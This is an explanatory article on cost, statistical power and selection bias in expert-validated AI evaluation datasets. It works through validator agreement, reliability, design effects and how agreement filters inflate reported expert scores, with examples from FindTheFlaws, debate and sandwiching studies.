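# Cost, statistical power and selection bias in expert-validated evaluation datasets

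## How expert-validated questions are made and used

An expert-validated dataset is a collection of difficult questions with answers that people with relevant training have checked. The questions may come from medical exams, graduate physics, contract law or competitive programming. AI developers use these datasets to measure what a model can do. Safety researchers also use them to test whether a person who does not know an answer can still tell when an AI system is giving a wrong one. Both uses rely on the work of a few paid experts, and the published figures depend heavily on how the dataset's makers used those experts' answers.

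### From a draft question to a published score

An author usually starts by writing a question and recording the answer they believe is correct. This answer key may be wrong, so one or more validators, who did not write the question, answer it themselves or review the author's answer. Their responses also give some idea of how hard the question is. If validators disagree with the key or with each other, someone, often a more senior expert, resolves the disagreement. The dataset's makers then keep only the questions that pass a filter, which may require that enough validators matched the key (an agreement filter) or that certain AI models got the question wrong (a model filter). Humanity's Last Exam, a broad academic test, used a model filter. Finally, the makers publish accuracy figures for experts, models and sometimes non-experts.

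Real datasets seldom follow this sequence exactly. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets for research on spotting errors in reasoning, and one of them, Python650, illustrates most of the steps and a few complications. The question in every item is whether a program solves a given problem. The team took 650 problems from CodeNet, a public archive of competition programming, each with a correct human solution, and had GPT-4 write a second version of each solution containing a subtle bug. They did not have to write an answer key by hand because CodeNet supplies test cases, and they used only the altered versions that the tests confirmed were broken. Half of the items (325) show a broken program that GPT-4 itself had failed to recognise as broken. The other 325 show a correct program and were not filtered by a model.

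Two programmers recruited by the data-labelling company Surge AI then judged each program independently. A programmer who thought it correct had to supply four test cases that it passed, and one who thought it wrong had to supply a case that it failed. In 32 items the two disagreed with each other or both contradicted the answer key, and a university lecturer with a PhD in computer science ruled on these. The team dropped two problems because their output depended on the interpreter running the code, which left 648. They flagged 15 more as unreliable, about half because a programmer had found a serious fault or ambiguity in the problem. The main results use the remaining 633.

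The two programmers gave the same verdict on 96.6% of the 648 problems and disagreed on about 22. By subtraction, both rejected a key based on test cases in the remaining eight to ten disputes. It took a third opinion to determine whether both programmers had made the same mistake or the tests had missed something.

The five models that the team tested in early 2025 scored between 67.6% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 97.2% (o3-mini) on the 633 problems, where guessing would give about 50%. The human expert score is 98.4%, but the expert was one of the two validators.

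### Questions that the judge cannot answer

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people or weaker models judge the work of more capable AI systems. In an experiment on such a method, the person or weaker model that must decide which answer is right is called the judge. The judge must be unable to answer the question alone, since otherwise a good score reflects the judge's own knowledge rather than the method. But the researcher must know the right answer to score the judge. Expert-validated questions meet both conditions because experts determine the answer key and the judge never sees it.

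Another reason to pay for experts is that they can identify the specific flaw in a solution. A judge can reject a flawed solution on spurious grounds and still be marked correct, and Recchia and colleagues argue that an oversight method which works this way may fail on harder problems. They therefore had validators record exactly what was wrong in each argument. A key that holds only "right" or "wrong" would have missed the faults that validators found in 323 of the 648 GPT-4 arguments defending the *correct* verdict in Python650.

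The best-known oversight method is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) describe in *AI safety via debate* as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both systems see a question and each commits to an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge then picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska while the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes two weeks. The judge does not need to have thought of passports beforehand. The method depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question to be settled case by case.

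*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate. In consultancy, the judge questions a single expert who argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, so a judge who always believes the expert scores 50%. In a variant called open consultancy, the expert chooses which answer to defend, and a judge who always believes the expert matches the expert's accuracy, which can be high. In one experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), the model was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who always deferred to it would have scored 75%.

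Michael and colleagues also show how much the choice of questions matters. Their judges answered questions about science-fiction stories they had not read, while the human debaters had the full text. The team used only questions from the reading-comprehension dataset QuALITY that most readers with 45 seconds got wrong and every reader with unlimited time got right. This selection guaranteed a gap between those who had read the story and those who had not. It seems to have worked, since the judge started out between 45% and 55% confident in either answer in 91% of the debates. Judges then reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. Other experiments with assigned consultants, some of them using AI judges, have also found higher accuracy with debate, according to the review in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

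Hiding a story from the judge is a cheap way to keep the judge ignorant. It is doubtful that results obtained this way carry over to a judge who lacks years of training, as FindTheFlaws points out. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few members of the public know, such as mirror life, and recruited non-experts as judges. In their main comparison, human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, while judges who questioned a single consultant did not improve (51% before, 49% after). The low starting points make the gain interpretable, because judges who began at 90% would have had little room to improve.

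Sandwiching is a more general design along the same lines. The researcher picks a task on which a model does better than non-experts but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only check the results at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the measure of success as the gap between what non-expert and expert supervision achieve.

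Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test of the idea in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and professional subjects, participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% when they could chat with a model. The model's own best score was 65.6%. The study used existing answer keys in place of specialists, and the 90% that the paper lists for experts is the MMLU creators' estimate of what a committee of experts would achieve.

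### Difficulty, chance and bias

Difficulty here means the share of a stated group that would answer a question correctly, so a lower number means a harder question. If 30 out of every 100 chemistry graduates would get a question right, its difficulty for chemistry graduates is 30%. The group has to be named because a question that is hard for one group may not be hard for another. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US standards agency, gives an example from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The question writers' labels ("hard undergraduate", "expert" and so on) were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for 22 language models.

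Any accuracy score also depends partly on luck, since a different set of similar questions would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the value that unlimited data would give. For questions marked right or wrong, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the observed accuracy and *n* is the number of questions. A score of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, in this case from about 72% to 88%. If researchers repeated the evaluation many times with new sets of similar questions, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

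The formula assumes that the questions are drawn independently from a large population of similar ones. Questions that share a passage of text violate this assumption, and on one reading test Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population they represent. People usually want to know the second, which is less certain, so two models can differ clearly on the set while it remains unclear which is better in general.

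Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect exists. For example, if debate raises judges' accuracy by ten points, and 80 out of 100 identical experiments would detect this, each experiment has a power of 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a study would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. A study with a minimum detectable effect of ten points will usually miss a true gain of five. The *Confirmation bias* team calculated power before recruiting, and chose a sample of 192 people for an 85% chance of detecting a small effect in their main test. Many teams do not do this calculation. *evalci* (2026), which presents software for it, cites earlier work showing that many standard language test sets are too small to reliably detect the differences that papers claim to find on them. The same quantities determine how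 many questions a comparison needs.

More data shrinks the standard error but doesn't reduce selection bias, the error that arises when what was kept differs systematically from what was meant to be measured. Selecting participants can cause this bias just as selecting questions can. One of Bowman and colleagues' five MMLU participants scored 84% without help, far above the other four, and was excluded because sandwiching requires participants who lack the knowledge in question. The remaining four averaged 57.2%; all five would have averaged 62.6%. The reason for the exclusion was sound, and Bowman and colleagues call the result "a real but unavoidable selection effect", but the 57.2% average describes people chosen for not knowing the answers rather than the full group the company first supplied.

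### Three accuracies under one name

Filtering questions raises the same problem, but it is easier to miss. "Experts score 75% on this dataset" can mean that experts got 75% of all the questions written, including those later thrown out. It can also mean that experts whose answers played no part in choosing the questions got 75% of the ones kept. Or it can mean that the makers computed the score from the same validation answers they had used to decide which questions to keep.

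Adversarial MedQA, another of the FindTheFlaws datasets, allows a rough estimate of all three. Recchia and colleagues had two clinicians answer each of 319 medical exam questions, most of which GPT-4 had answered wrongly. They treated a question as reliable if at least one of the two matched the key, and 222 passed. One clinician answered the entire set and matched the key on 52.0% of it, or about 166 questions, all of which passed the filter by definition. That clinician's score on the questions kept is therefore 166 out of 222, or 75%, and the increase comes entirely from removing questions. The team did not use this 75% figure, which is calculated here from the published counts. They instead brought in outside clinicians, who matched the key on 53.6% of the questions kept. Some of the 21-point gap may come from differences in skill between the first clinician and the outsiders.

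The Python650 team calculated its expert score from the second validator's verdicts rather than testing outside programmers. They disclose this and present the score as a lower bound on what experts can do. The reuse probably had a limited effect on the score, because test cases had fixed the answer keys before either validator saw them and only 32 problems, about 5%, were ever in dispute. The published confidence interval, 97.4% to 99.4%, is exactly what Miller's formula gives for 98.4% on 633 questions, and it accounts only for sampling error. The expert's 1.2-point lead over o3-mini is smaller than the amount by which rulings on the 32 disputed problems could have raised or lowered the expert's score.

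## What a few validators can measure

Because experts are expensive, many datasets have only one, two or three expert answers per question. With two answers, a question's score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Suppose every question in a medical dataset were equally hard, and 53% of clinicians would answer each one correctly. With two answers per question, about 22% of the questions would score 0%, 50% would score 50%, and 28% would score 100%. The dataset would seem to include very easy and very hard questions, even though all of the variation was due to chance.

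Some review procedures don't measure how difficult questions are for people. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a process in which graduate-level reviewers gave feedback on each question, and organisers and expert reviewers then approved it. An approval shows that a reviewer thought the question was sound, but not how many experts would have answered it correctly.

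### How much of the spread is noise

The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. If each question gets *k* independent answers, the variance of the question scores has two parts:

variance of scores = *B* + *W*/*k*

*B* is the variance in true difficulty between questions. *W* is the variation within questions, which for right-or-wrong answers is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of experts who would get a question right. *W*/*k* shrinks only with more answers per question, not with more questions.

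With two answers per question, a researcher can estimate *B* from how often both validators get the same question right. If all questions were equally hard and the validators worked independently, the chance that both were right would be the product of their accuracies. Any excess over that product estimates *B*.

Adversarial MedQA reports the counts needed for this calculation. The lead clinician answered all 319 questions and matched the key on 166. A pool of clinicians split the second review and matched the key on about 172. At least one of the two answers matched on 222 questions, so both matched on 116, exactly one matched on 106, and neither matched on the 97 that the team set aside. If all the questions were equally hard, both answers would have matched on about 90. The excess gives a *B* of 0.083, while the variance of the two-answer scores is 0.166, so half of the apparent spread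 in difficulty is noise.

Reliability is the share of the variance that reflects real differences between questions. Here it is 0.50 for two answers and 0.33 for one. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts that if one answer has reliability *R*, the average of *k* answers has reliability *kR*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*R*). The table applies the formula to the medical questions. The middle column gives the standard error of a single question's score when half of all clinicians would get it right.

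| Answers per question | Standard error of one question's score | Reliability of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 0.33 |
| 2 | 35 points | 0.50 |
| 3 | 29 points | 0.60 |
| 8 | 18 points | 0.80 |
| 18 | 12 points | 0.90 |

These reliabilities probably overstate how well clinicians' answers measure difficulty, because *B* includes anything that makes two clinicians both match or both miss the key, such as a mistake in the key.

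Studies of different kinds of judgement suggest that similar numbers of raters are needed. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of creative drawing, reports that single ratings of a drawing's creativity in an earlier collection had a reliability of 0.39, which rises to 0.84 for the average of eight. Its own protocol collects 12 ratings per drawing. For the ratings of meaning in *SCRIBE* (2026), a reliability of 0.90 would take about 14 raters per item when the items appear out of context and 25 to 29 when they appear in context. Expert-validated question sets rarely have close to this many raters per item.

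Questions with extreme scores tend to score closer to the average when they are tested again. The best guess for a question's true difficulty lies between its observed score and the average for the set, and is halfway between them when reliability is 0.50. On the medical set, where the average is 53%, fresh clinicians should get about 26% on the questions that both original clinicians missed and about 76% on those that both got right. These estimates assume that true difficulties follow a smooth spread called a beta distribution. Some questions scored 0% only because both clinicians happened to slip, and a new pair will mostly not repeat that. Two answers are therefore poor evidence that any one question is "hard", even if they are good enough for estimating the average over hundreds of questions.

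### Answers that come from the same people

That average has a weakness of its own, since the same few people usually supply all the answers. If one of them is unusually good at cardiology or careless with drug doses, this affects every question they answer. Survey statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*

Here *m* is the number of answers per person and *r* is the correlation between answers from the same person. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

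If nine people answer 319 questions between them, about 35 each, and *r* is 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 34 × 0.05 = 2.7. The 319 answers are then worth about 118 independent ones, and the standard error of the average rises from 2.8 percentage points to 4.6. For questions that about half of people get right, an *r* of 0.05 means that people's true accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. Giving the same nine people more questions has diminishing returns, because their answers could never be worth more than 9/0.05 = 180 independent ones. If *r* is 0.01, the design effect at 35 questions each is only 1.34.

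The nine in this example correspond to the pool that shared the second review of Adversarial MedQA. According to Recchia and colleagues, the pool consisted of seven UK-licensed doctors, who answered between 34 and 70 questions each, and two others who answered 35 each: a pre-registration doctor near the end of the UK licensing process and an international surgical resident eligible to practise in the United States. These counts add up to at least 344, so either some questions had more than one answer from the pool or one of the figures is slightly off. Each clinician matched the key on between 50.7% and 58.8% of the questions they answered.

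These figures are too imprecise to rank the clinicians. With 35 answers, a person's accuracy has a standard error of about 8 points, and nine equally skilled people would typically show a gap of 20 points or more between best and worst. The actual gap was 8 points, which gives no sign that the nine differed in skill, so *r* may be close to zero for this pool. A different nine might vary more. The problem is worse for the lead clinician, because 319 answers from one person provide a lot of information about that person but very little about how another clinician would do.

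Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show how much it can matter to ignore who gave which answer. They simulated a comparison between two AI models, one with responses taken from human raters and the other with the same responses except that 30% had been changed at random. In a dataset of social media comments rated for toxicity, the same raters had judged all 20 comments in a batch. The simulated comparison needed 500 ratings to find a statistically significant difference in accuracy when it ignored the batches, and 2,500 when it kept them together. The factor of five is rough because the team tried only a few totals (500, 1,000, 2,500 and so on), and people disagree about toxicity for reasons that don't apply to physics problems. But in other subjects too, an analysis that treats repeated answers from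 one person as independent will overstate the study's power.

People may also respond differently to the same instructions. Recchia and colleagues' clinicians could read GPT-4's long answer to each question but not the answer key. For the first 149 questions, they did not know that the team had chosen questions that were hard for GPT-4. Before the remaining 170, the team told them that the model got only 20% of the set right. The lead clinician then agreed with GPT-4 less often (57.6%, down from 69.1%) and matched the key more often (57.6%, up from 45.6%). The pool's rate of matching the key hardly changed, from 53.7% before the hint to 54.1% after it.

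The pool's steady score makes it unlikely that the later questions were easier. Still, this was not a randomised experiment, and the lead clinician may have improved with practice. The difference between the lead clinician's change and the pool's is also uncertain, at about 12 points with a standard error of 6 or 7. These results suggest that a sentence of instructions can move one validator's score by about ten points, more than the gap between the best and worst clinicians in the pool.

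### Who counts as an expert

MedQA's questions assume US medical practice, but most of the clinicians trained in the UK. When a British GP disagrees with the answer key, the GP may be wrong, the key may be wrong, or the two countries may recommend different treatments. The surgical resident, who had passed the US licensing exams, matched the key in 57.1% of cases, the same share as the pre-registration doctor, but 35 questions are far too few to detect an advantage from US training. The 54% score is for mostly UK-trained doctors who could search the internet, reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question, and saw an AI answer that was frequently wrong. US specialists working from memory might do better or worse.

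Credentials help, but they don't guarantee that a validator's judgments are correct. Of the 20 people who validated the FindTheFlaws version of GPQA-Diamond, 17 had a PhD in a relevant field, and the team reassigned questions when validators said they lacked the expertise. For the legal questions, the team hired six licensed US attorneys, three for each area of law, and chose as primary reviewer the one whose annotations correlated best with the others'. This is a sensible way to avoid an eccentric reviewer, but it also favours people who share their colleagues' good and bad habits.

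The most instructive disagreement concerned Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar. The primary reviewer had chaired the committee that defines the language, and the secondary reviewer had four years' experience in the Lojban community. The secondary reviewer objected that in 18 of the 48 questions, neither of the two sentences offered was grammatical. The primary reviewer replied that speakers disagree about whether breaking the rules in question makes a sentence ungrammatical, and that the official answers were clearly better than the alternatives. A third expert might have sided with either of them. More answers would show how opinion divides among Lojban speakers, but would not settle the question, because the convention itself is disputed. Recchia and colleagues marked the disputed questions so that other researchers can leave them out.

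### Agreement and shared mistakes

Teams often report how far their validators agree as evidence that the answers are sound. Raw agreement can mislead, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if each person kept their usual mix of answers but gave them independently of the other. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. For the two programmers' 96.6% agreement on Python650, where chance alone would have produced about 50%, kappa is about 0.93. On the medical questions, the lead clinician and the pool were both right or both wrong 67% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of 0.33, the same as the reliability of one answer.

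Kappa depends on how lopsided the answers are. If two reviewers each approve 95% of questions, they will agree about 90.5% of the time by chance, and an actual agreement of 91% gives a kappa of 0.05. A kappa this low might mean that the reviewers were careless, or that nearly all of the questions were fine.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same principle to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It allows for any number of raters, missing answers and ratings on a scale, so it suits a pool whose members each see only some of the questions. The average of many ratings can be reliable even when alpha is low. In *TasteBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models predict the taste of food, 627 untrained consumers had an alpha of 0.077, but the reliability of the whole panel's ranking was 0.825 because averaging cancelled out most of the disagreement between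 individuals. Two or three validators with the same alpha would have produced a very unreliable ranking.

Both statistics also assume that people reached their answers separately. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers to compare proposals for AI safety research, had them discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, and then kept the labels in which they reported strong confidence. *TASTE* estimates human agreement on the resulting 92 pairs at 77%. Discussion can correct misunderstandings, and Baig and colleagues found it important for producing a usable benchmark. But agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who answered separately, since one persuasive colleague can change everyone's scores.

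Neither kappa nor alpha shows who is right when people disagree. Latent-class models estimate this from the pattern of answers. In the best-known version, which A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published in 1979, each item has a true category that nobody observes, and each person has their own error rates, such as a 10% chance of calling a broken program correct. The procedure starts from something like a majority vote. It estimates each person's error rates as if the vote were right, uses those rates to recalculate the probability that each item belongs to each category, and repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. People who often go against the consensus end up with less weight.

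The model's crucial assumption is that validators' errors are independent of one another, given the true category. If three validators are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors, a unanimous answer is right 98.5% of the time. If 10% of the questions mislead all three, but their errors on the rest are independent and each validator's overall accuracy is still 80%, a unanimous answer is right only 86% of the time. The model would still assign its highest confidence to unanimous answers, including those where all three validators were misled.

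With only two or three validators, it is hard to check the assumption that their errors are independent. Two people answering yes-or-no questions can produce four combinations of answers, whose frequencies give three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: the share of items whose true answer is "yes" and two error rates for each person. With three people there are seven numbers and seven unknowns, so the model can be solved under suitable conditions, but no numbers are left over to test whether the errors were independent.

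On Adversarial MedQA, the clinicians' mistakes were almost certainly related to GPT-4's. The lead clinician agreed with GPT-4 on about 201 questions, but GPT-4 matched the answer key on only 64, so at least 137 of those agreements were on answers that the key marks wrong. The lead clinician differed from the key on 153 questions in total, and on at least 137 of them, or about 90%, chose the same answer as GPT-4. The same calculation for the pool gives at least 108 of about 147. Each question has four wrong options, so mistakes unrelated to GPT-4's would have matched its answer only about a quarter of the time.

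GPT-4's arguments may have persuaded the clinicians, doctors and language models may independently tend to choose the same wrong options, or the answer key may be wrong in some of these cases. A latent-class model can't distinguish these explanations from the answers alone. That requires outside evidence, such as the test cases for Python650 or an answer from someone who has not seen GPT-4's argument.

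### The best of the pool as a baseline

A paper that compares an AI model with "human experts" has to turn several people's results into one number. *FindTheFlaws* uses a single expert as the baseline for its legal and Lojban arguments, and a majority vote of three clinicians for surgery. A majority vote is usually harder to beat, because three people who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, reach about 90% by voting. *TasteBench* instead calculates the size of the human panel that a model matches, which is about two tasters for its best model.

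A third option is to use the best individual's score as the baseline, which then depends on how many people took part. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 10 people will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 24 about 1.95. Some of that lead is luck. If ten experts who would all get 70% in the long run each answer 50 questions, the highest score will be around 80%, and whoever got it should expect to fall back to 70% on the next 50.

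*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models choose and interpret machine-learning experiments, using the best human attempt as the baseline. It recruited 24 experts with experience at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Each expert worked on a research task with up to 40 hours of computing time on one GPU, while a fixed AI agent wrote the code. The models worked under the same limits. The main measure is how much less computing time a model needs than the human baseline to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

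The model was compared with the best of about three experts on each task, not the best of 24, because the 24 were spread over eight tasks, with at least two people on each. For three people the expected maximum is only 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and for two it is 0.56. Had all 24 attempted every task, the baseline would have been about 1.1 standard deviations higher. Jaffe and Sherburn report a large variance in human performance, so this increase could be large, and the lower end of the interval leaves little margin for a higher baseline.

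In other ways, the comparison disadvantages the model. The model's figure is an average over six runs per task, while the human baseline counts only the best attempt, so a typical expert would presumably have done worse than the baseline. The result is good evidence that Opus 5.5 is more efficient than an average expert recruited for these tasks, but much weaker evidence about how it compares with the best experts in the profession.

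The confidence interval also leaves out uncertainty in the human baseline. Jaffe and Sherburn calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the tasks and the models' runs, but kept the baseline fixed, although a different two or three experts per task might have set a quite different standard.

Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, developers should report how many people took part in a human baseline, what qualifications they had, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers should also briefly justify using a baseline that is neither the mean nor the same measure as the model's score. For a design like TasteVal's, the useful number is how many people did each task, because with 24 people in total, the top score on a given task could be the best of anywhere from two to ten people.

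Developers were not yet following the STREAM standard closely when it appeared. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports on frontier models from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. Weaker areas across the industry included publishing example questions and describing in detail the conditions under which the models were tested.

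## What happens when only questions that experts agree on are kept

Many dataset makers calculate their expert score from the same answers they used to filter questions by agreement. The filter can remove most of the questions with wrong answer keys, but it also drops some questions only because the validators made a mistake. Dropping those questions raises the expert score above what other experts would achieve.

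### How reusing the answers raises the score

Suppose two experts each answer the same 100 questions. The questions are all equally hard, and each expert has a 60% chance of getting any one of them right, independently of the other. On average, both experts will be right on 36 questions, exactly one on 48 and neither on 16. Together they give 120 right answers out of 200, or 60%.

If the makers keep every question that at least one expert got right, they drop the 16 on which both failed. The remaining 84 questions have 168 answers, including all 120 right ones, so the experts now score 71%, or 0.6/(1 − 0.4²). If the makers require both experts to be right, 36 questions remain and the score is 100%, as it would be for any two people who were both right on at least one question. The remaining questions are no easier than the dropped ones in either case. New experts whose answers were not used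 to choose the questions would still score 60%.

The size of the error depends on the rule, the number of validators and how often they are right. With three validators and a rule that keeps a question if at least one of them answers it correctly, the reported score is 64%. With two experts who are right 95% of the time, the same rule would give a reported score of 95.2%, an error of only 0.2 percentage points. The error is therefore largest on questions that experts often get wrong, which are the questions that makers of difficult datasets look for.

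Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, give a formula for the gap between the score on a selected set and the score on everything:

gap = Cov(*A*, *C*)/P(*C* = 1)

Here *A* is 1 if the answer being scored is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *C* is 1 if the question stays in the set and 0 if it is removed. The covariance is the probability that both are 1, minus the product of their separate probabilities. When one right answer out of two is enough to keep a question, every right answer keeps its question in the set, so the covariance is 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.84 = 0.096. Dividing by 0.84 gives the 11-point gap. If all questions are equally hard, a fresh expert's answers are independent of the filter, so the covariance and the gap are both zero.

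### When some questions really are harder

Suppose difficulty varies between questions, so that an expert's chance of answering correctly follows a beta distribution with parameters 1.2 and 0.8. Experts still average 60%, but that chance ranges from nearly 0% to nearly 100% across questions, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. A single answer then has a reliability of 0.33, about the same as on the medical questions in Adversarial MedQA.

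If a share *p* of experts can answer a question, two experts will both get it right with probability *p*², which is 81% when *p* is 90% but only 9% when *p* is 30%. A filter that requires both to be right therefore favours easy questions. It keeps 44% of the set, the average of *p*² over the distribution. New experts would score 80% on the remaining questions (the average of *p*³, 0.352, divided by 0.44).

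The rise from 60% to 80% comes from a real change in the questions, but the further rise to 100% is an error caused by scoring experts on the same answers used for filtering. The table shows both effects for three common rules.

| Difficulty | Right answers required | Questions kept | Score from the filtering answers | Fresh experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1 of 2 | 84% | 71% | 60% |
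| Equal | 2 of 3 | 65% | 78% | 60% |
| Equal | 2 of 2 | 36% | 100% | 60% |
| Varying | 1 of 2 | 76% | 79% | 69% |
| Varying | 2 of 3 | 62% | 86% | 75% |
| Varying | 2 of 2 | 44% | 100% | 80% |

A reported score of 100% is compatible with a true score of 60%, 80% or another value. The share of questions that survive gives some indication, since 44% is more than the 36% expected if all questions were equally hard. Readers lose this evidence too when only the surviving questions are published.

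Selecting which problems to count can change a score even when nobody reuses an answer. Pan and Pan studied tests of whether an AI model's written reasoning determines its answer. In such a test, a researcher alters one step of the problem and checks whether the model's answer changes as it should. Some published analyses include only problems that the model originally got right. On 1,000 arithmetic tasks given to the model GLM-5.3, this restriction raised the share of appropriate responses by 7.4 percentage points. The original answer and the response to the alteration were separate measurements, so the increase came from changing which problems counted.

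### Filtering on non-experts too

Some dataset makers add a second filter to select questions that non-experts cannot answer. Suppose three non-experts attempt each question, each with a 35% chance of success, and the makers keep a question if at most one of them gets it right. If all questions are equally difficult and the answers are independent, nobody solves 27.5% of the questions and exactly one person solves 44.4%, so the filter keeps 71.8%. None of the answers to the first group are right and one in three is right on the second, so the reported non-expert accuracy is (0.444/3)/0.718, or 21%, although new non-experts would still score 35% on the kept questions.

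If the questions have four options, 21% is below the 25% expected from blind guessing. Unusually tempting wrong options can cause a score below chance, but a filter like this one can cause one on its own.

Combining the two filters makes the gap between experts and non-experts look larger than it is. In this example, the true gap is 25 points (60% against 35%). If the dataset's makers keep only questions that at least one of two experts and at most one of three non-experts answer correctly, they report 71% against 21%, a gap of about 51 points, even though all the questions are equally hard. Requiring both experts to be right would raise the gap to 79 points.

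When difficulty varies, the second filter also selects questions that are truly harder for non-experts. If non-experts averaged 35%, with a spread like the experts', new non-experts would score about 22% on the surviving questions, while the dataset's makers would report 13%.

This matters for oversight research because oversight methods are meant to narrow the gap. Suppose a researcher gives new non-experts a useless AI assistant and compares their score with the published baseline. In the equal-difficulty example, they score 35% against a published 21%, so the assistant appears to add 14 points. Researchers can avoid this mistake by testing their own judges without help, as Carro and colleagues did before each debate. Michael and colleagues chose reading questions with a double filter of the same kind, but they too recorded where their own judges started.

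### The 97 flagged medical questions

Adversarial MedQA used the lenient rule with two clinicians. Recchia and colleagues flagged 97 of its 319 questions as unreliable because neither clinician's answer matched the key. Dropping these questions raises the second reviewers' score from 54% to about 77%, and the lead clinician's to 75%, simply because it removes only questions that both had been marked wrong on.

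If the beta model with a reliability of 0.33 is right, new clinicians of the same ability should have scored about 65% on the 222 questions. The outside clinicians scored 53.6%, with a standard error of about 3 points. A difference in skill may explain some of the gap. The first two clinicians may also have tended to succeed on the same questions for reasons other than difficulty, in which case the model overestimates how much easier the questions became for new clinicians.

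The filter raised GPT-4's score from 20% to 28%, because it kept 62 of the 64 questions GPT-4 had answered correctly but only 160 of the 255 it had missed. Part of this increase may have occurred because the clinicians read GPT-4's answer before giving their own.

The two clinicians also agreed with each other more often on the flagged questions than on those that passed. They chose the same answer on 60.8% of all 319 questions but on only 51.8% of the 222 that passed. These percentages imply that on about 79 of the 97 flagged questions, both clinicians chose the same answer and it differed from the key. If their mistakes had been spread evenly over the four wrong options, they would have chosen the same wrong answer on about 24.

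GPT-4 usually agreed with the clinicians. The lead clinician disagreed with both the key and GPT-4 on at most 16 questions, so both clinicians and GPT-4 gave the same answer on at least 63 or so of the 79. A filter based on agreement with the key treats these questions the same way whether the clinicians were right, mistaken or persuaded by GPT-4. It can drop a question whose key is wrong, but it cannot correct the key, even when both clinicians gave the right answer.

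The pass rate rose from 63.1% for the first 149 questions to 75.3% for the last 170, after the team told the clinicians how badly GPT-4 had done. If the higher rate had applied throughout, about 240 questions would have passed instead of 222. The comparison was not randomised, but a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (*p* = 0.021).

### Wrong keys removed and hard questions lost

Agreement filters are popular because they work well against isolated mistakes in the answer key. Suppose 100 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and two experts independently answer each question. Each expert's answer matches a correct key 60% of the time and a wrong key 10% of the time. If the filter requires at least one match, it keeps 756 questions with correct keys and 19 with wrong keys, so the share of wrong keys falls from 10% to about 2.5%. If it requires both experts to match, it keeps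 324 questions with correct keys and one with a wrong key, which lowers the share to 0.3%.

Leaving the wrong keys in would also have distorted the expert score, by making it too low. In this example, experts match the key on only 55% of the unfiltered questions, because the wrong keys count against them. Fresh experts would match it on 59% of the questions that pass the lenient filter, close to the 60% they achieve where the key is right. The filter has therefore made the questions a better test of experts, but reporting the original validators' score of 71% on them would overstate how well experts do.

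The benefit depends on experts rarely making the same mistake as the author. If the wrong keys reflect common misconceptions that half of experts share, the lenient filter keeps 75 of the 100 wrong keys and the strict one keeps 25. Wrong keys then make up 9.0% of the questions left by the lenient filter and 7.2% of those left by the strict one, not much below the original 10%.

The strict filter in the first example reached its 0.3% by discarding 576 of the 900 correctly keyed questions. In practice, most of the discarded questions would be hard ones. A correctly keyed question that one expert in five can answer has a 36% chance of passing the lenient filter and a 4% chance of passing the strict one. For a question that nine in ten can answer, the chances are 99% and 81%. A strict filter therefore leaves few examples of the work that scalable oversight is meant for, which even experts struggle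 to judge.

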